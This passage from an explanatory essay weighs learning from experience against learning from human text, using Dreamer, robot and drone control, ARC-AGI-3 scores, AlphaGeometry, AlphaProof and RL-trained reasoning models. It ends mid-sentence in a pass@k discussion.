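3. The value function estimates how much reward would follow after the last step. If an imagined sequence turns out better than expected, the policy becomes more likely to choose those actions.
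4. The policy plays the real game, and its new experience corrects the world model.

Suppose the agent is standing next to iron ore, and the value function estimates that it will earn 2 more points. In an imagined sequence, the agent mines the ore, which earns 1 point, and ends in a state worth 1.5. The total of about 2.5 is higher than the estimate, so those actions become more likely, even though the agent hasn't yet tried them in the game. When Dreamer plays the actual game, it follows its policy without searching ahead, unlike MuZero.

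Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for only about 3% of its value, so the agent would learn almost nothing about cutting its first tree from a single reward for the diamond. The researchers instead gave it one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. These came close enough together for the value function to connect each one to the next.

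The set-up helped the agent in other ways. Crafting an item took one abstract action instead of a series of mouse movements. Blocks broke faster than in the normal game, because an agent that acts partly at random has trouble holding a key down for long. One press of the jump key lasted 200 milliseconds, long enough to work. The agent also received exact counts of what it was carrying and a record of the most it had held of each item, which indicated the milestones it had passed.

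Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer for 100 million steps, equivalent to about two months of non-stop play. Every copy found at least one diamond during training, while three other RL methods found none. Even at the end, though, Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of games. It used one graphics processor for nine days, while OpenAI's project used 720 for the same time. OpenAI's agent had harder controls, however, because it used an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

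So human examples aren't necessary in Minecraft if people supply the intermediate steps in another form. The list of milestones contains much of what an agent would learn from watching a player, although the agent still has to work out how to reach each one. Dreamer also supports Sutton's view that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not just from reward. Performance fell much further when Hafner and colleagues stopped observation reconstruction from shaping the world model's codes than when they stopped rewards and values from shaping them.

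Its successor, Dreamer 4, starts from recorded human play, so it doesn't learn from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learns its world model and a first policy from the recordings, then improves the policy with RL inside the model's predictions. It got diamonds in 0.7% of attempts, using mouse and keyboard controls, without ever practising in the real game. Avoiding practice in the real environment is useful for robots, which can break things while they practise.

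### Real machines

Learning by trial and error in the real world is slow and likely to damage the robot, so most researchers train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to the machine. The simulator never models friction, motor strength or delays exactly. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies these at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that includes the real ones.

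Learning from scratch has worked very well for walking. Nikita Rudin and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy by simulating thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for rough ground. The policy was rewarded for moving at a requested speed and penalized for things like jerky movements. Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported in 2022 that a similar robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

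The drone Swift, built at the University of Zurich, earned reward for approaching the next gate on a racecourse while keeping it in its camera's view. It practised for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation, and the researchers used data from a few real flights to correct the simulator. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) report that it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, whose neural network controlled the motors directly, beat human champions at an international competition in Abu Dhabi.

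Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center (2022) trained a policy in a simulator to control a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The reward measured how closely the plasma's position, shape and current matched a target. On the real machine, the policy controlled 19 magnetic coils and briefly held two separate plasmas at once. In October 2025, DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak that Commonwealth was building.

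Robot hands have been harder to train, because contact between fingers and objects is difficult to simulate. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional program chose which face to turn. The hand finished 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest scrambles. Many later systems begin with human examples. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trains its robots on demonstrations first, then uses RL on the robots' own attempts. In November 2025 it reported that this RL more than doubled the robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks. Humanoid robots often learn acrobatic movements by trying to match recordings of people.

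Robots can sometimes learn without a simulator. Philipp Wu and colleagues (2022) put an earlier version of Dreamer on a four-legged robot, which learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in an hour of real experience. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned to withstand the pushes within ten minutes. This is close to what Sutton wants from an agent, and it was possible because the robot did most of its practice inside a learned world model. But walking gives an almost continuous reward and falling over does little harm, whereas surgery gives less frequent rewards and mistakes can injure the patient.

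### A learning rule that no person designed

In all these systems, people wrote the agent's learning rule. Temporal-difference learning, for example, moves the value of a state towards r + γV(s′) because Sutton chose that target. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a second neural network, the meta-network, to choose the targets.

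Each agent outputs a policy and several sets of predictions. Some predictions have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, but others start with none. The meta-network takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and its own outputs, and produces a target for every output, which the agent then trains towards. The researchers ran a population of agents in many games and let each one make a series of these updates. They then calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have changed the updated agents' reward, and adjusted the network in the direction that raised it. Repeating this process many times uses the agents' experience to improve the learning rule. Some of the predictions without a fixed meaning came to rise shortly before large rewards.

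A learning rule developed on 57 Atari games scored higher on those games than any earlier rule, including MuZero's. Games that played no part in its development are a better test. It beat every published method on the 16 games of ProcGen, which have randomly generated levels. It also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game, without the game-specific knowledge that contestants had used. A second rule, developed on 103 games and other tasks, reached human level in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft.

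This result is some of the best evidence for the bitter lesson since AlphaZero, because a general method with a lot of computation beat rules that experts had refined for decades. Researchers still designed the framework, including the kinds of prediction an agent makes. Only the learning rule carried over to new games. An agent that used it in ProcGen still started with random weights and nothing learned from other games. According to Kahn, Oh will run reinforcement learning at Silver's company.

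### Games with rare rewards

No entry in the 2021 NetHack contest came close to winning the game, including the one that finished third. To win, a player must descend through about 50 levels of monsters, fetch an amulet and bring it back up. This can take tens of thousands of moves, and a player who dies has to start over. The best entries were programs with hand-written rules, and they scored almost three times as much as the best neural network.

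The Atari collection includes a few games with the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. DQN scored zero. Hafner and colleagues compared several methods after 200 million frames:

| Game | Human | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30 | 799 | 384 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 1,852 |
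| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent has eight possible actions and the first reward requires 12 particular actions in a row, random play will reach it about once in 69 billion tries. People do much better because they recognise objects such as keys and ladders on sight.

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) got around this with Go-Explore, which records promising places, returns to them and explores from there. It scored far above earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In its simplest form, however, it returns to a place by reloading a saved game, which an agent in the real world can't do.

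### One network for each task

When Patel interviewed Sutton, he relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general method for training specialists, because each game needed its own trained network. Ord wondered whether rewards carry too little information for any RL system to learn more than one thing at a time, or whether the limit came only from how DeepMind had set up MuZero.

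Sutton attributed this to the set-up, telling Patel, "It was not their ambition to have one agent across those games." He thinks of an agent as like a person, who lives in one world that may contain both chess and Atari. The two games are then different states of that world, and the question is whether learning in one state helps in another. He was more critical than Ord about such transfer, and his criticism covered the whole field: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere."

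An older result supports Sutton's answer to Ord. In 2018 Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once, and its median score was higher than a human player's. So RL can teach one network many tasks. But the network was playing games it had practised, which is much easier than using what it learned in one game to play another. Even new levels of the same game can be difficult. When Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI designed ProcGen, they found that an agent might need to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before it played unfamiliar levels as well as familiar ones. One response is to generate training levels automatically.

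Most of the successes so far share three conditions. The agent could practise extensively, in a simulator or on hundreds of consoles. Somebody could write the reward as a formula, though choosing a good one sometimes took knowledge of the game, as in Dota 2 and Minecraft. And each network had only one task. Drones and walking robots have used skills learned in simulation in the real world, but on narrow tasks, such as flying to the next gate in a race, rather than the open-ended problems that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

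### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small puzzle games that test whether an agent can cope with a task it has never practised. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the actions do and how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", and assume only a basic grasp of objects, geometry, physics and goals. At least two out of ten untrained people completed each game.

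The score depends on how many actions an agent takes. For each completed level, it is

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

with an upper limit slightly above 1. An agent that needs 20 actions where the reference player needed 10 gets 25%. An agent that needs 100 gets 1%, so searching at random earns almost nothing even when it succeeds.

A small network that learned by RL won the foundation's preview contest in the summer of 2025, which used three hidden games. The network, StochasticGoose from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those first, relying on chance to find a winning combination. It had plenty of time for this, since the rules allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

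When the full benchmark opened in March 2026, with new games, the best language model scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. The scores were low partly because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise that reasoning when it grew too long.

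The next models did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, those published on 4 December. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, while the provider's adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
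| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, tracked the state in its own shorthand, and used both to plan. Other researchers have built this approach into the harness. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 5 writes what it learns about a game as small programs, checks them against what happened and withdraws those that fail. It scored 99.9% on the 25 public games, compared with 40.7% for the same model under the standard harness. These figures are weaker evidence than those in the table because the public games are easier and available to everyone, and in 22 of them the scored run came after practice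 sessions.

These agents do much of what Sutton asks for. They act, observe what follows, build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. But their weights stay fixed, what they learn remains in their context, and they started from language models trained on text. Tufa Labs had won the preview with a small RL network. ARC Prize (2026) reports that in June it led the 2026 contest with an open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs then won the final with 72.56%.

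The results don't isolate the effect of text, because the leading models were also trained with a great deal of RL, and their developers don't publish which tasks they used. The foundation suspects that earlier models were trained on puzzles resembling its previous tests, so it keeps most of the new games secret. Still, language models have the highest scores on this test, even though it deliberately excludes language and culture and so should have suited agents that learn from scratch.

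## What do AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof owe to human data, and what to their own practice?

The effects of text and practice are easier to separate in two Google DeepMind systems that solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated theorems, without any human proofs. AlphaProof started with human text and human proofs, then practised against a proof checker.

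### Geometry from random diagrams

A geometry proof often depends on a point that the problem never mentions. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry does it in three steps:

1. A symbolic engine, which is a program that applies fixed rules of geometry, derives every fact it can from AB = AC. It runs out of new facts before it reaches the conclusion.
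2. A language model reads the problem and proposes an extra point, D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine tries again. BD = DC because D is the midpoint, AB = AC is given, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The two triangles have the same three sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.

On harder problems the model and the engine take several turns. Problem 3 from the 2015 Olympiad needed three extra points.

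The engine can't choose such points by itself because there are infinitely many. Human contestants learn which ones to try from solved problems, but very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can use. Trinh and colleagues therefore made their own by generating nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and having the engine derive everything that followed from each. A program then traced which points and steps the proof of each derived fact had used.

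Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC and two of its altitudes, which meet the opposite sides at D and E and cross at H. The engine finds that AH is perpendicular to BC. Only A, B, C and H appear in that theorem, but the proof also uses D and E. The program removes D and E from the problem and keeps them in the proof as an example of extra points worth adding.

After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used extra points. They trained a small transformer on these from random weights, with ordinary next-token prediction. None of the 30 Olympiad problems in their test appeared among the 100 million.

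AlphaGeometry's language model learns by imitating a symbolic engine's proofs, not from its own attempts, so AlphaGeometry isn't a reinforcement-learning system. People supplied the rules of geometry and the list of constructions for drawing random diagrams, and they translated each test problem into the engine's language. A computer generated all the theorems and proofs the model was trained on.

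Whatever the engine derives about a triangle is true of that triangle, so its synthetic data describes the real subject. Sutton's objection that synthetic data describes only a small world therefore does not apply to plane geometry.

### What the language model added

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 test problems, close to the 25.9 an average gold medallist would solve. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with extra points from GPT-4, a general language model trained on human text, and 18 with geometers' rules of thumb for choosing them. When Trinh and colleagues trained the model only on proofs with extra points, AlphaGeometry solved 21, so learning what the engine can deduce unaided also helped the model choose points. AlphaGeometry also solved 21 when the model was trained on a fifth of the full training data.

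Later work makes the model's contribution look smaller. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of the 30 problems. The comparison may not be fair, since a system with a faster engine or more computing time can try more points. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined AlphaGeometry with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 27. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes another system, TongGeometry, whose search used statistics from 196 human-written problems.

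| System | Source of the extra points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 | Model trained on human text | 15 |
| Engine with rules of thumb | Human geometers | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Model trained on random diagrams | 25 |
| HAGeo, random version | Chance | 25 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written rules | 28 |
| TongGeometry | Models and search informed by human problems | 30 |
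| AlphaGeometry2 | Models trained mainly on random diagrams | 30 |

AlphaGeometry2 had a much faster engine and was trained on about 300 million generated theorems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* on a fuller set of 50 problems, covering all the Olympiad's geometry from 2000 to 2024. It solved 42, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for an average gold medallist.

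They also ran one of the few direct tests of whether human text helps. They trained two models on the generated proofs, each with 3.3 billion weights. One started from random weights, and the other had already trained on public mathematics datasets. The pretrained model began with a lower loss, but the other caught up after 200 billion tokens, and the two solved about the same number of Olympiad problems. The models proposed slightly different points, so a search that used both kinds solved more. In this narrow subject, where examples were plentiful, human text gave a temporary head start.

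The system is still limited by the geometry that people built into it. Six of the eight problems it missed involve concepts its language can't express, such as inequalities. The other two need advanced techniques that the engine doesn't have, such as inversion. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might help with these two problems.

### How AlphaProof practised

AlphaProof works on algebra and number theory in Lean, which has no equivalent of AlphaGeometry's engine to produce unlimited proofs from nothing. DeepMind used human material to get it started and then let it learn by trial and error. Matěj Kripner and Milan Straka of Charles University in Prague have built an open prover on the same plan. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, also list how much computing AlphaProof used at each stage, in TPU-days (one of Google's AI chips running for a day):

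| Stage | Material | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Human text and code, then about 100,000 human proofs in Lean | 10 TPU-days for base training |
| Translation | About 1 million human problems, turned into 80 million Lean statements | 100,000 TPU-days |
| Reinforcement learning | AlphaProof's own attempts at those statements | 80,000 TPU-days |
| Practice on a single hard problem | Machine-written variants of the problem | Up to 500 TPU-days per problem |

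The translator was a version of Gemini, Google's language model. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain that it didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Even so, AlphaProof's developers used more computing time to translate human problems than for the main round of practice.

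During practice, AlphaProof is given what remains to be proved and writes a tactic, a command that Lean carries out. Suppose it has to prove that n × m = 0 exactly when n or m is 0. One tactic splits each number into two cases, zero and non-zero. That leaves four goals, and the agent has to prove them all but can work on each separately. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero tries the most promising tactics, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

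In Kripner and Straka's version, the reward is minus the depth of the finished proof. If the hardest of the four cases needs three more tactics, the proof has a depth of four and its reward is −4. The value function learns to estimate this reward for unfinished proofs, so the search favours short proofs.

The network trains on every proof that Lean accepts. AlphaProof mostly works on statements it has never solved or solves only some of the time, and it searches longer on those it has repeatedly failed to solve. As it improves, it can learn from harder problems.

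If a problem is still too hard, AlphaProof practises on that problem alone, which its developers call test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes variants of the problem. For an inequality about three numbers, one variant might set two of them equal, and another might extend the inequality to n numbers. A copy of the trained network then works on the variants and the original together, and each proof it finds changes its weights. According to Chen and Jiang, it often finds proofs this way that the general network had missed after days of searching. Sutton wants systems that learn on the job, and AlphaProof comes closer to this than most, although this training is limited to a single problem.

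### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds by adding one point to the diagram. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

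People translated the problems into formal language before the systems attempted them. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems needed up to three days for some problems. AlphaProof spent part of that time practising on variants of the problems, so its score doesn't show what the general network could do without that practice.

The score also doesn't show how much AlphaProof owed to its initial training on human data. Kripner and Straka think some such training is necessary, because it is hard to write tactics that are both valid and varied. Their network chooses from about 50,000 tokens. If only one particular three-token tactic would work, a network choosing tokens at random would find it about once in 128 trillion tries, so it would almost never find a proof to learn from.

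Their own prover trained on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 steps from human Lean proofs. Human proofs still made up a tenth of its data during reinforcement learning, to keep the training stable. Adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub brought no improvement, so they left it out.

### A hundred thousand proofs and a hundred million

Silver helped coordinate the AlphaProof project, and he and Sutton present it as an early success for learning from experience. In their account, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more.

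The number of human proofs is consistent with the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Kripner and Straka extracted 92,927 proofs from a recent version, about 90% of those written with tactics, so that version contains around 103,000 tactic proofs. AlphaProof trained on an earlier and presumably smaller version.

Silver and Sutton's figure of a hundred million proofs is harder to confirm. Nature Asia's press summary of the 2025 *Nature* paper gives 80 million translated statements, while DeepMind's announcement mentions only "millions of problems" proved or disproved. A hundred million proofs would average more than one per statement, even counting those AlphaProof never solved. That is possible, because AlphaProof attempts many statements repeatedly, but Silver and Sutton may have been giving a rounded count of problems.

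A ratio of a thousand to one understates the human contribution. It omits the text and code used in pretraining, the million problems that people wrote, and the large body of human writing that enabled Gemini to translate those problems. Mathlib supplied definitions as well as proofs, and DeepMind writes that AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible without the people who built Mathlib. Counting proofs also gives a lemma from advanced algebra the same weight as one of eighty versions of a school inequality.

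People chose the problems, but nobody had written proofs for most of those 80 million statements, so AlphaProof couldn't learn them by imitation and had to find them itself. Chen and Jiang consider this practice the key to AlphaProof's advantage over earlier provers that learned from a fixed set of proofs.

### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

A year later, in July 2025, language models scored higher without Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, earning 35 points, enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits. DeepMind's 2024 announcement had already mentioned promising tests of a natural-language system.

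Both companies said they used reinforcement learning. DeepMind also gave its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. Neither company published its full method.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a later system in more detail. Its developers started with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a language model with 550 billion weights, and 15,879 difficult proof problems from a collection based on the Art of Problem Solving website. They made one specialist version by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning. In use, the models write candidate proofs, judge them and use the criticism to revise them. Because no program can check a proof in ordinary prose, the developers had to train a model to judge proofs. They kept all the valid examples in which it gave full or half marks, but only some of those in which it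 gave zero, so that bad proofs wouldn't dominate the training data.

Other developers have trained different systems with the same proof checker, Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a language model that learned by RL to use Lean as a tool. It practised on public problem sets and on textbooks that its developers had translated into Lean, including some from a well-known graduate series. It sometimes started from a proof sketch in ordinary language or a summary of its own failed attempts. The developers dropped any problem it had solved more than three times. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for American undergraduates, and two other systems solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle, which also uses Lean, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad with the help of informal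 reasoning.

On MiniF2F, a set of contest and undergraduate problems, the first Seed-Prover scored 99.6% and Kripner and Straka's prover scored 50.8%. The gap may reflect very different computing budgets as well as training on text. Pretraining the language model behind one much weaker rival took about a thousand times as much computation as Kripner and Straka's whole project. They consider it an open question whether a small network with tree search could match a large language model on an equal budget.

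Wide reading has a more obvious use in research. Chen and Jiang describe Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that can search the web. Its developers had it go through 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved four by itself. For nine others, it helped find published solutions that the database had missed. An agent that had learned only by practising in Lean could perhaps have proved those nine again, but it couldn't have found the published solutions.

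### The proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no human had proved. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus.

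On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

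MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of working with Claude. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about how they trained the models behind these proofs, so outsiders don't know, for example, how much of the reinforcement learning involved Lean. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. In that case Lean seems to have been used to check a finished proof, whereas AlphaProof uses it to guide the search.

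Supporters of learning from experience can point out that nobody could have trained a model to imitate these proofs, because they didn't exist. The new construction for Unique Games is also hard to explain as a copy of anything in print. If the models gained the necessary skill by practising on problems with checkable answers, Silver and Sutton were right about where discoveries would come from. But the models might already have had that skill after pretraining, and the companies haven't released the comparisons needed to find out.

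Supporters of learning from text can point out that all these systems started that way. AlphaGeometry, the specialized system that learned without human proofs, never got beyond plane geometry, while general language models went from school contests to several branches of research mathematics in about two years. The language models also needed much less built in by hand for each subject.

AlphaGeometry2 suggests that these arguments are compatible. Human text gave it no lasting advantage because a program could generate hundreds of millions of relevant examples from scratch. Trinh and colleagues think the same method could work elsewhere, but each new subject would need a way to generate random problems and a powerful engine to derive facts from them. Most of mathematics has neither, and until it does, text is the easiest source of problems and of first guesses at how to solve them.

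### Known rules

Sutton's reply to Patel, that mathematics is computation and the empirical world has to be learned, applies to all these results. If a tactic fails in Lean, AlphaProof can go back and try another, but a doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug can't undo the dose.

The reply fits AlphaProof better than it fits later language models. Kripner and Straka distinguish provers that receive Lean's response after every step from those that write a whole proof before Lean checks it. The second kind must predict what each step will leave unproved, so it needs a world model of Lean as well as a policy. Models that write long proofs in English have even less help, but they have learned to predict the consequences of their steps, though in a domain whose rules never change.

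Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include programs that a computer can score, which DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already improves by trial and error. It could in principle include drugs, but a clinical trial takes years, while Lean can test a proof step almost instantly.

If Sutton sets aside a language model's proofs because mathematics is a special case with known rules, however, he can't count AlphaProof as evidence that agents will learn from experience in medicine or business. AlphaProof had the same known rules, and it also started from human text.

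## Does reinforcement learning teach a language model anything it had not learned from text?

Researchers can compare an open model before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison that is missing for the 2026 proofs. Interest in such comparisons grew after DeepSeek released its R1-Zero model in January 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues applied RL directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. They skipped that step because they suspected that imitating human solutions, which often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them, would limit what the model tried.

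The model was prompted to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It received a verifiable reward for a correct answer or a working program and a further reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but none for the content of that reasoning.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers. GRPO compared each answer's reward with the group average and rescaled the difference to get the answer's advantage:

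advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare correct answer much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

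Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's.

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly started writing "wait" much more often as it reconsidered a step. It mixed English and Chinese, so the company added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning to the training of the product version, DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on those examples brought the same base model to 59% on the AIME before any RL.

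R1-Zero's RL training used no worked solutions, but its base model had already been trained on many. Guo and colleagues say the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. In their view, this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and RL then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

### Could the base model already do it?

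Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much the base model can do by giving it more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If RL raises the success rate per attempt (pass@1) to 90%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) hardly changes. In that case, RL may have made the model more likely to produce a solution it already knew, without teaching it a new one.

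These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on olympiad-level problems that it hadn't practised:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model had the highest pass@256 of the four. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, in problems with pictures, and with larger models. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

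RL can improve a model's average performance while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and RL raises the rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 99.4% to 50%.

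A model given hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

They then tested distillation, which is training a model on text that a stronger model wrote. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. In this comparison, imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve and RL did not, which is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton would predict. But DeepSeek-R1 had been trained partly by RL, so its text contained some of what it had learned from experience.

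RL needs the base model's prior to find any reward, but Yue and colleagues think the prior also limits RL. Nearly everything the model tries comes from that prior, so it seldom discovers anything far outside it. They suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment, and cite the era of experience as a description of this approach.

Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems just by raising the probability of steps it could already take. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would produce the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, far more than anyone could run. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 90%, the model would produce the whole proof about 12% of the time.

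### Training for longer

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that most RL runs were too short to show what the method can do. They used prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced periodically so that training could continue. They reported that the trained model outperformed its base model on many tasks even when both were allowed many attempts per problem (large k), including some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt.

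In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released RL models. All 20 started from models that already reasoned at length before answering. Yang split each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" means giving an answer before the token limit, and "reliability" means being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the RL model's score on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL model got wrong in all eight.

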